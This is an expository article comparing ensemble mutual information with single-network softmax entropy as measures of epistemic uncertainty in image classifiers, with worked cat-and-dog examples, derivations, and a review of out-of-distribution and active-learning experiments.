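# Mutual information in deep ensembles and softmax entropy in single networks as measures of epistemic uncertainty

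## What do mutual information and softmax entropy measure?

Epistemic uncertainty in a prediction comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and suitable further data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however much data is added. Researchers often use one of two measures to estimate epistemic uncertainty in neural-network classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Softmax entropy measures how evenly a single network spreads probability over the classes. Mutual information measures how much the outputs of several networks, usually a deep ensemble, disagree. Softmax entropy requires almost no computation beyond the prediction itself, while mutual information multiplies the computation needed to train and run the classifier by the number of networks.

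In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the prediction. The right next step depends on the kind of uncertainty.

Suppose a phone app labels photos of pets as cat or dog. One user submits a blurred photo of a small animal at dusk, facing away from the camera. The photo lacks the detail needed to identify the animal, and more training photos would not supply it, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Another user submits a sharp photo of a sphynx, a hairless breed of cat, but the training set contained no hairless animals. Any vet would recognise the cat, and a modest number of labelled sphynx photos would probably teach the app to do so, so this uncertainty is epistemic.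 The distinction depends partly on the model. If the app also received a recording of the animal's voice, the dusk photo might no longer be ambiguous, which is one reason Gillis and Trappenberg call the numerical split a modelling convention.

### Softmax entropy in a single network

A classifier of this kind ends in a softmax layer. The network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A deterministic network, meaning one trained network with fixed weights, gives one such probability vector per input, and its Shannon entropy is

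H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Some papers use the base-2 logarithm and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The entropy is 0 when a single class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when every class has the same probability, which makes 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. The vector (0.88, 0.12) has an entropy of about 0.37.

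Training ties softmax entropy to aleatoric uncertainty. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, which means that the forecast matching the true class frequencies gets the best expected score (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*). Suppose that 70% of a large number of near-identical dusk photos show cats. The output with the lowest expected loss is then (0.7, 0.3), which has an entropy of 0.611, and more photos would only determine that output more precisely. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a model of fair coin flips, for which the best possible prediction is (0.5, 0.5) no matter how many flips are in the training data.

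This argument applies only to inputs that resemble the training data. It gives no reason to expect any particular entropy for the sphynx, since no training example constrained the network's output there. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) states that, in principle, a single softmax vector captures only aleatoric uncertainty, because it treats the relation between inputs and class probabilities as exactly known. Expressing doubt about that relation requires more than one candidate for it.

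### Deep ensembles and the posterior

The standard way of getting several candidates comes from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They train several networks of one architecture on the same data, each with a different random initialisation and a different random order of examples, and average the probability vectors with equal weight. They recommend five networks. They also tried bagging, which gives each network its own random resample of the data, but it made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks generally do better with more. The members of a deep ensemble therefore differ only through the randomness of training. They should produce similar outputs where the data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere.

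Bayesian statistics gives a reason to interpret such disagreement as ignorance. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the settings that best predict the training labels. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. To make a prediction, the Bayesian averages the outputs of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. If settings that fit the training data equally well give different outputs for the sphynx, the data are not enough to determine what it is. Gillis and Trappenberg note that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

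Nobody can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly, so practitioners use a Bayesian approximation such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of one network at prediction time and treats each thinned network as a sample. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the deep ensemble as a non-Bayesian alternative to such methods. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that the Bayesian formulas still apply to ensembles. Random initialisation and stochastic training produce a distribution over trained weights, and each ensemble member is a draw from it, whether or not that distribution resembles the true posterior.

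### The entropy identity

Let an ensemble have M members, let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let q(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) be the average over the members. There are two ways to get an entropy out of this. One can average the vectors and then take the entropy of the result, H(q), which is the predictive entropy. Or one can take each member's softmax entropy and then average those numbers, which gives the average member entropy, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). The mutual information, I, is the difference:

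I = H(q) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

In words, predictive entropy = mutual information + average member entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues label the terms predictive, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty respectively.

So far this is true by definition, and one might wonder why a difference of two entropies should have anything to do with disagreement. The link runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability vector lies from another. From p to q it equals Σₖ p(k) ln[p(k)/q(k)], which is 0 when the two vectors are the same and positive otherwise. The mean divergence of the members from their own average is

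(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln[pₘ(k)/q(k)]

= (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln pₘ(k) − Σₖ [(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)] ln q(k)

= −(1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + H(q)

The second line splits the logarithm of the ratio into two logarithms. The expression in square brackets is q(k), so the last term becomes the predictive entropy and the whole expression becomes the mutual information. Mutual information is therefore the average KL divergence of the members from their consensus. In a footnote, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define the disagreement of an ensemble as the sum of these divergences, which is M times the mutual information, though they don't use that name.

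Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when all members output the same vector. It cannot exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal stress, so an ensemble whose average prediction is confident always has low mutual information, even when that prediction is wrong. It also cannot exceed ln M for an ensemble of M members, which is 0.693 for two members and 1.609 for five, however many classes there are.

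A calculation for the cat-or-dog app, with two members, shows the terms at work. Each pair gives the probability of cat, then of dog.

| Photo | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a tabby | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Blurred animal at dusk | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
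| Sphynx | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The blurred animal and the sphynx have the same predictive entropy because their averaged vectors are the same, but mutual information is 0 for the blurred animal and 0.637 for the sphynx. Someone who had trained only one of the two networks would see a softmax entropy of 0.056 for the sphynx, the same as for the tabby. They would consider the prediction safe with either network, even though only member 1 classifies the sphynx correctly.

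The numbers in the table are extreme. If the members output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), they favour different classes, yet the mutual information is only 0.086, out of a predictive entropy of 0.673. If both networks had given the sphynx (0.01, 0.99), its mutual information would be 0, because ignorance raises the measure only to the extent that it makes the members differ.

The term "aleatoric" also fits the average member entropy only for some inputs. Take a photo of a ferret. There is no true frequency with which ferrets are cats or dogs, so there is no ambiguity for the members' entropies to match. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore apply the term only to inputs that the training distribution could produce. For an input with zero probability under that distribution, the conditional probability of a label is undefined.

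### Where the measure came from

Mutual information came into use as a rule for choosing which data to collect. In active learning, an algorithm picks which unlabelled examples a person should label next, so that the model learns as much as possible from few labels. A criterion from information theory that dates back to the 1950s is to pick the example whose label should on average reduce the entropy of the posterior the most. This is hard to compute directly because it requires the entropy of a distribution over many parameters and a new posterior update for every possible label of every candidate example.

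*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) rearranged the criterion. The expected drop in posterior entropy is the mutual information between the parameters and the unknown label. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can compute it from the label's side instead, as predictive entropy minus average member entropy, where "members" are draws from the posterior. This form needs only entropies over a handful of classes and no trial updates. It also works for Gaussian process classifiers, the paper's main case, which have infinitely many parameters and for which the original form is poorly defined. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because the value is highest where individual parameter settings give confident predictions that contradict one another. The paper also explains that predictive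 entropy alone is a poor criterion for classification because it can repeatedly send the annotator to examples near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, where another label teaches little.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the same subtraction to split total uncertainty explicitly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They worked on regression, where the network predicts a number, and used Bayesian networks with an extra random input to represent noise. In one toy problem, they drew 750 points from a noisy curve, clustered in three places with sparse stretches between. The estimated mutual information was highest in the sparse stretches, whereas the total uncertainty did not distinguish them from the clusters. They then ran active learning on three toy problems for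 150 rounds each. Choosing points by mutual information gave a better final test log-likelihood than choosing by total uncertainty on two of them (−1.79 against −1.92, and 1.18 against 0.57). On the third, the results were about equal because the two quantities rose and fell together.

Mutual information tracks how much the model still has to learn about an input, which depends only partly on how scarce the data are near that input. In one of those experiments, on a simulated system with complicated random dynamics, data were scarcest in one corner of the state space, but mutual information peaked in a different corner, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

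Smith and Gal used mutual information to detect manipulated images given to image classifiers, with samples from Monte Carlo dropout in place of exact posterior draws. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy but low mutual information, so a detector based on entropy would wrongly flag it as manipulated. Smith and Gal also explained why earlier detectors had succeeded with a cruder score, the variance of the class probabilities across samples. Up to a constant, that variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. For the sphynx in the table, the variance summed over both classes is 0.480, and the mutual information is 0.637.

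### How researchers test the measures

Researchers cannot observe epistemic uncertainty directly. An ordinary dataset contains a label for each image but no record of how much a given network had left to learn about that image. Wang and colleagues note that because no ground truth exists, researchers generally judge a measure by how useful it is in some downstream task.

The most common task is out-of-distribution detection. An out-of-distribution input comes from a source other than the training distribution, often from a class the model never saw. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for the letters than for new digits. Researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve),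 which is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three letters score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and three digits score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. The letter scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Random scores would give 50% on average. Another summary, FPR@95, is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the out-of-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

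AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, so multiplying every score by five leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot show whether a mutual information of 0.3 is too high or too low for a given input. The choice of out-of-distribution inputs is a larger problem. In *probly*, a software package with a benchmark study, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) train on the photo collection ImageNet and report separate results for "near" datasets, whose images resemble ImageNet's, and "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images best in its experiments, but warned that this does not make it better in general, because the task depends on how the out-of-distribution examples are constructed.

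The test's results also depend on the in-distribution data, and standard benchmark datasets contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that predictive entropy is itself a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is low throughout. On such data, mutual information therefore gains no advantage from excluding ambiguity. The test also does not assess how well either measure detects ignorance within the training distribution, for example about a rare breed of dog.

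Active learning, the task for which Houlsby and colleagues wanted mutual information, is another test of these measures. Mukhoti and colleagues start with 20 labelled digits, train a classifier, add labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty, retrain, and repeat until they have 300. The better measure is the one that lets the classifier reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. This test comes closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because a measure does well by finding inputs the model can learn from.

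Active learning results also depend on factors other than the quality of the uncertainty estimate. In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, selecting examples to label by total uncertainty worked at least as well as selecting them by epistemic uncertainty, and on tabular data most methods failed to beat a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples. They suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near decision boundaries and that labels from there are still useful, which conflicts with the argument of Houlsby and colleagues. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, ensembles did clearly better than a single network, but mostly because an ensemble predicts better. Ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples matched a single network that used a good selection rule. A learning curve is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimate unless the same model has also been run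 with random selection.

A more literal test is whether a measure falls as training data are added, as epistemic uncertainty should by definition and aleatoric uncertainty should not. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasing fractions (1% to 10%) of Dirty-MNIST, a version of MNIST with many deliberately ambiguous digits. Average softmax entropy stayed roughly the same, so it behaved like a measure of aleatoric uncertainty on these digits. Feature density, which scores how probable an input's internal representation is given those of the training data, rose as the inputs became more familiar. The test is limited because it measures only the direction of change and does not compare inputs. A score that shrank by the same factor for every input would pass, but it would not help tell the sphynx from the tabby.

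Some datasets allow a more direct check because many people labelled each image. Hofman and colleagues treat the distribution of those labels as a reasonable approximation of the true class probabilities, and so of the aleatoric uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses such data to study epistemic uncertainty, which it interprets as regret, the extra loss a prediction incurs compared with the best possible one. It examines whether methods that do well on the usual tasks also estimate regret well.

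Ranking methods by regret mostly gives a different order from ranking them by out-of-distribution detection or active learning. On CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images with many human labels each, the regret ranking had a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.18 with the ranking by near out-of-distribution detection, 0.04 with the ranking by far detection, and 0.18 with the active-learning ranking. On APPA-REAL, a collection of face photographs with many guesses of each person's age, the correlations with near and far detection were much higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, but the correlation with active learning was −0.08. The results also depended on the loss function. When regret on CIFAR-10H was computed with other losses, its correlation with out-of-distribution detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. Regret and active learning disagree partly because the value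 of a new label depends on how it changes the retrained model, and an input with high regret today may not be the one whose label changes the model most.

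## Why can the softmax entropy of one network miss its ignorance?

In the two-member example, each network alone gave the sphynx a softmax entropy of 0.056, the same as for the tabby. Even without a mistake in training, this can result from the form of the output, the way networks extrapolate, or the internal representation that the output layer receives.

### One vector for two kinds of uncertainty

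A cat-or-dog classifier has only one number to set, the probability of cat, because the probability of dog is whatever remains. Training fits that number to the frequency of cats among photos of a given kind, so it can't also show how well the data support it. Similarly, if a weather forecaster gives only a percentage, a 50% chance of rain could be based on decades of records for similar days or on no records at all. A classifier with more classes outputs more numbers, but training fits those to class frequencies too.

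Unlimited computing power wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose someone averaged the outputs of all weight settings under the exact posterior and then trained one network to reproduce the average. That network's softmax entropy would equal the predictive entropy, which is equally high for the sphynx and the blurred animal at dusk. The user therefore couldn't tell which photo more training data would help with.

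Mukhoti and colleagues designed Dirty-MNIST to expose this confusion. They encoded pairs of digits with a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images into short codes and decodes them again), mixed the two codes and decoded the mixture. They sampled several labels for each new image from the class probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers. Half of Dirty-MNIST consists of these ambiguous images, and the other half is ordinary digits. The researchers trained three classifiers with different architectures on Dirty-MNIST, then tested them on pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. Softmax entropy separated clothes from digits with an AUROC of 83% to 84% in all three, so a randomly chosen digit had higher entropy than a randomly chosen item of clothing about one time in six. The entropies of the clothes overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits. These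 AUROCs are still far better than chance, and Dirty-MNIST contains much more ambiguity than standard benchmarks do.

In a workshop paper, *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, the same five researchers (Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021) were blunter, advising against using either predictive entropy or softmax entropy to detect out-of-distribution inputs in practice. They objected that predictive entropy flags ambiguous but familiar inputs, a problem that curated benchmarks hide. Their further objection to softmax entropy was that it is unreliable on the out-of-distribution inputs it is supposed to detect. The idealised network above would not have this second problem, since its entropy would at least be high for the sphynx.

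### Extrapolation beyond the training data

The cross-entropy loss is a sum over training examples. Two networks with the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ on inputs outside the training set, such as a sphynx. A network's outputs away from the training data depend on its architecture, its random initial weights and the course of its training. For one common family of architectures, we can prove what these outputs approach far from the data.

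Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network computes a single affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions with one affine function each. Every region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α moves it outward along a ray. The ray cannot leave a region and return, because the stretch in between would also have to lie inside the region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one.

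Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens to the softmax probabilities in that last region. The score for class k is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is the row for class k in the region's matrix and aₖ is a constant. On a given ray vₖ · x is a fixed number, so each score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the class with the highest rate pulls away from the rest. Its probability tends to 1, and the softmax entropy tends to 0. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

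Suppose the cat score increases by 0.5 relative to the dog score for each unit of α, and the constants are equal. At α = 2 the network gives cat a probability of 0.73, with an entropy of 0.582. At α = 10 the probability is 0.993 and the entropy is 0.040, and at α = 20 the entropy is only 0.0005. Softmax entropy therefore falls almost to zero as the input moves further from the training set, where a measure of the network's ignorance should rise.

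Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant before the softmax. In this example, dividing by 5 only moves the point where the network reaches a probability of 0.993 from α = 10 to α = 50. Rejecting inputs with low confidence fails too, because confidence is high on the inputs that should be rejected.

The problem depends on how the network computes its scores, as well as on the softmax function. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Each bump shrinks towards zero with distance from its centre. Every score is therefore close to 0 far from all training points, and each of the K classes has a probability close to 1/K. Softmax entropy is then near its maximum, as it should be.

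The ReLU theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so a photo of a sphynx cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. In their experiments, adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident outputs on them lowered confidence on noise and also on images from unrelated datasets. This fits the more general explanation that a network can be overconfident on unfamiliar images because no training example pushes its outputs on them towards an even spread.

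Inputs without a fixed range are common in tables of measurements. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) focuses on medical data, where a change of hospital or patient population can shift individual features. It proves that as one feature grows while the others stay fixed, the output of a ReLU network again approaches a fixed vector. The proof requires that the matrix of the last region contain no zeros, a condition that failed for about 6.3% of the points plotted for one classifier. If the matrix entries for the growing feature also differ between classes, a single class ends up with all the probability.

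The main theorem extends the result to several networks, including deep ensembles. As the feature grows, maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information all approach fixed values. Suppose each of five members ends up with nearly all its probability on one class. The average member entropy is then close to 0, and mutual information depends only on how the members split between classes. It tends to 0.673 if three members favour cat and two favour dog, but to 0 if all five favour cat.

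Ulmer and Cinà conclude that none of these measures can reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs when the conditions hold. But the theorem itself proves only that the scores level off, and a score that levels off at a high value would still flag the input. Their experiments on "half moons" data, two interleaved crescents of points with one class each, had mixed results. A single network produced large open-ended regions of constant confidence. Mutual information was lowest around the training data, but with Monte Carlo dropout it also had large regions where it barely changed. The flat regions were least apparent in an ensemble trained with a method that encourages its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the theorem extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use.

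Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,000 points in two crescents. The softmax entropy of one network and the predictive entropy of an ensemble of three were both high only along the boundary between the classes. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so the ensemble's mutual information must also have been low away from the boundary. They attribute such failures mainly to the simplicity of the data, which leads all members to generalise in the same way. Mutual information therefore helps with arbitrary extrapolation only if different training runs extrapolate differently.

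### Feature collapse

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes the class scores from those features alone. If an unfamiliar image produces the same features as a familiar one, both get the same class probabilities and the same softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues, following van Amersfoort and colleagues, call this feature collapse. Ordinary training does little to prevent it. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs does not need features that distinguish ferrets from cats, so a photo of a ferret may get the features of a typical cat.

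Among the three classifiers trained on Dirty-MNIST, feature density distinguished clothes from digits with an AUROC of 71% in LeNet, a small early architecture, and 89% in VGG-16, a larger one. It reached 99.9% in a ResNet-18 with shortcut connections between layers and a constraint on its weights, which together help to keep different inputs apart in feature space. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that densities can overlap for reasons other than collapse, so the two lower figures suggest collapse but do not prove it.

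The ResNet-18's features separated clothes from digits almost perfectly, yet softmax entropy did no better with it than with the other networks. The AUROC was 83.0% for the ResNet-18, 84.2% for LeNet and 84.0% for VGG-16. Feature collapse can make softmax entropy miss an unfamiliar input, but softmax entropy can also fail without it. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. A change in the features that leaves those sums unchanged does not affect the probabilities, however far it moves the input from the training data. Entropy even falls when a change raises the leading score relative to the others.

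### Five networks and a gap in the data

Mukhoti and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each input is a single number x and each label is 0 or 1. Both labels occur between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5, so the data are ambiguous there. There are no training data between −2 and 2. They trained five networks and compared each network's softmax entropy with the two ensemble measures.

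| Region | Softmax entropy of each network | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous data, 3.5 to 4.5 on either side of 0 | High | High | Low |
| Gap in the data, −2 to 2 | High, low or in between, depending on the network | High | High |

The training data constrain all five networks to similar probabilities in the ambiguous regions, but the networks' predictions differ in the gap. A single network's entropy there could be high or low, and someone who had trained only that network could not tell whether another random seed would have given the opposite result.

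This illustration has only one input dimension, but the researchers found similar variation in large image classifiers. They trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) and tested them on SVHN (photos of house numbers). The distribution of softmax entropies on the house numbers varied considerably between networks. However, this variation had limited practical effect on this pair of datasets. Softmax entropy still had an average AUROC of 94% over 25 training runs with the same architecture, presumably because the entropy on house numbers, though erratic, tends to exceed the low entropy on clear, familiar photos.

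The variance of softmax entropy across networks was largest at intermediate mutual information and smaller at both ends of the range. At the low end, this is expected if the networks give nearly the same output. At the high end, the entropy identity limits how much the entropies can vary. Predictive entropy is at most ln K, so as mutual information approaches ln K, the average member entropy must approach 0. Nearly all the networks are then confident, but in different classes. Softmax entropy is therefore low in almost every network for the inputs on which the networks disagree most, including the sphynx, and retraining with a new seed would probably not reveal the problem.

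### A proof that some members rank a pair the wrong way

Mukhoti and colleagues turned the link between disagreement and misleading single entropies into a theorem, their Proposition 5.2. Write P(x) for the predictive entropy of an input x, I(x) for its mutual information, A(x) for its average member entropy and Hₘ(x) for the softmax entropy of member m. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that for some δ ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0

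I(x₁) > I(x₂) + δ and |P(x₁) − P(x₂)| ≤ ε

In words, the ensemble has clearly more mutual information on x₁, but its predictive entropies for the two inputs are similar. The proposition is that a set of members with positive probability then satisfies

Hₘ(x₁) < Hₘ(x₂) − (δ − ε)

The proof starts from the entropy identity, which gives A(x) = P(x) − I(x) for each input. Subtracting the identity for x₂ from the one for x₁ gives

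A(x₁) − A(x₂) = [P(x₁) − P(x₂)] − [I(x₁) − I(x₂)] < ε − δ

because the first bracket is at most ε and the second is greater than δ. The left side is the average over all members of Hₘ(x₁) − Hₘ(x₂). If this difference were at least ε − δ for every member, the average would be at least ε − δ too, which contradicts the inequality. Some members must therefore have a smaller difference, and they must have positive probability, since a set with zero probability cannot affect an average. In an ensemble of M networks, this means at least one network. One can also apply the proposition to the distribution of all networks that the training procedure could produce, and then it refers to a positive share of random seeds.

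If δ ≥ ε, these members have lower softmax entropy on x₁ than on x₂, so they rank the two inputs in the opposite order to mutual information. If δ < ε, the right side of the proposition exceeds Hₘ(x₂), so no member has to reverse the order.

In one example, the five members of an ensemble disagree about photo A but all give the same output for photo B.

| | Probability of cat, members 1 to 5 | Softmax entropy, members 1 to 5 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
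|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | 0.99, 0.96, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.056, 0.168, 0.688, 0.688, 0.688 | 0.611 | 0.458 | 0.153 |
| Photo B | 0.7 for all five | 0.611 for all five | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

The predictive entropies are equal, so ε is 0, and δ can be any number below 0.153. Mutual information is higher for photo A than for photo B. Three of the five members also have higher entropy on photo A, but members 1 and 2 have lower entropy on it. A network picked at random from the five would therefore rank the two photos in the same order as the ensemble's mutual information 60% of the time.

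Extending the proof slightly gives a minimum share of members that reverse the order. A member's entropy can differ between two inputs by at most ln K, so if a share s of the members has lower entropy on x₁, the average difference is at least −s ln K. Since that average is below −(δ − ε), s must exceed (δ − ε)/ln K. In the example, the average difference is −0.153 and ln K is 0.693, so the minimum is 22%. That means at least two of the five members, and the table shows exactly two. With ten classes, ln K is 2.303, and the same difference would guarantee only about 7%.

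### How far the proposition reaches

Mukhoti and colleagues also summarise the result more loosely, writing that if an ensemble gives one input more mutual information than another, at least one member will necessarily give the first input lower softmax entropy. This is false without the condition on predictive entropy, which the summary omits. Suppose both members of a two-network ensemble give a photo of a tabby the probabilities (0.99, 0.01), but give a second photo (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The second photo has higher mutual information (0.086 against 0), but both members also give it higher softmax entropy (0.500 and 0.673, against 0.056).

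The proposition also doesn't establish how often real pairs of inputs have similar predictive entropies. An ambiguous digit and an item of clothing may well have similar entropies, and so may the animal at dusk and the sphynx. But a clear photo of a tabby has a different entropy from a sphynx on which the ensemble's members disagree, and curated benchmarks consist mostly of clear photos. An AUROC counts all pairs, so softmax entropy can do well on such a benchmark even if it fails on many of the pairs to which the proposition applies.

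A more basic limit is that the proposition compares the two measures only with each other, not with the true epistemic uncertainty. It shows that softmax entropy is wrong about a pair only on the assumption that mutual information is right about it. Mukhoti and colleagues rely on experiments for that assumption. They argue that because the mutual information of ensembles works well in practice, for example in active learning, the softmax entropy of a single network might not. They also acknowledge that some architectures may not behave this way.

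The numbers in the last table could also describe a pair of photos for which the premise fails. Suppose photo B shows a ferret to which all five networks happen to assign the same probabilities, and photo A shows an ordinary dog from a slightly unusual angle. The networks have far more to learn about ferrets than about dogs, yet mutual information is 0 for the ferret and 0.153 for the dog. Members 1 and 2 still rank the photos in the opposite order from mutual information, but in this case their ranking is correct.

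## Where has mutual information done better than softmax entropy?

The case against softmax entropy depends on evidence that mutual information ranks inputs correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues ran the main experiments, releasing their paper in 2021 and publishing the final version in 2023. They wanted to promote feature density as a replacement for ensembles that needs less computation. Mutual information was one of the methods they hoped to match or beat, so they had little incentive to overstate its performance.

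### Growing training sets

Softmax entropy did not fall as networks trained on larger fractions of Dirty-MNIST. Mukhoti and colleagues also ran this test on CIFAR-10, and computed the mutual information of a five-network ensemble on both datasets. Each number below is an average over test images.

| Training data | Softmax entropy of one network | Mutual information of five networks |
|---|---|---|
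| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.741 | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.658 | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.830 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.319 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 0.275 | 0.048 |

On new photos, the average softmax entropy of a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 was only 0.04 higher than that of a network trained on the whole dataset. The ensemble's mutual information fell by about 90% from the smaller training set to the full one. If the single network's entropy is typical of the ensemble's members, more than half of the ensemble's predictive entropy on the smaller set came from disagreement between members, which a single network's softmax entropy doesn't measure.

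### Active learning with clean and ambiguous digits

Active learning is a harder test, because the measure has to pick out individual inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues compared a single ResNet-18 with an ensemble of three on ordinary MNIST digits. The single network reached 90% test accuracy after 245 labels when digits were selected by softmax entropy. The ensemble reached it after 185 labels with predictive entropy and after 155 with mutual information.

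Mutual information thus saved 90 labels compared with softmax entropy, but 60 of those came from moving to an ensemble and its predictive entropy, which changed the classifier as well as the selection rule. Only the remaining 30 came from the choice of measure alone. Mutual information also required more computation. The researchers retrained after every five labels, so it took 27 rounds and 81 retrained networks, against 45 rounds and 45 networks for softmax entropy. The extra training is worthwhile when labelling requires a radiologist, but not when anyone can label an example in a second.

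Because ordinary MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous images from Dirty-MNIST. Suppose the three networks are given an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, and all three output (0.5, 0.5). They are also given a clean 4 in unfamiliar handwriting, for which two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and the third outputs (0.1, 0.9).

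| Image | Softmax entropy of any one network | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between 4 and 9 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Clean 4, unfamiliar handwriting | 0.325 | 0.657 | 0.332 |

Both entropies are higher for the ambiguous image, whose two plausible labels are about equally likely, while mutual information is higher for the clean 4. With 60 ambiguous images for every clean one, selecting by entropy can fill every batch of five with ambiguous images.

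The results fit this account. Accuracy peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy and was significantly higher with mutual information. Accuracy with feature density reached 70% with 240 labels, and the ensemble's predictive entropy fell further behind it as labels accumulated, although predictive entropy had worked fairly well on clean digits. This is the clearest evidence that subtracting the average member entropy can matter, since using more networks did not prevent the problem in the dirty pool on its own.

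The experiment was favourable to mutual information in some respects, though. Mukhoti and colleagues used an ensemble's mutual information to filter out "junk" images when they built the ambiguous ones. Presumably they removed images with high values, which would leave those on which that ensemble mostly agreed. They then discarded its networks, and a new ensemble trained on 20 digits need not agree on the same images, but the filter may still have favoured mutual information. The pool also had an extreme ratio of 60 ambiguous images to each clean digit, whereas real collections of photos or medical scans contain some ambiguous images but few are 98% ambiguous. Random selection from this pool would find only about five clean digits among the 280 images added to the training set, so even a modest ability to avoid ambiguous images helps a lot.

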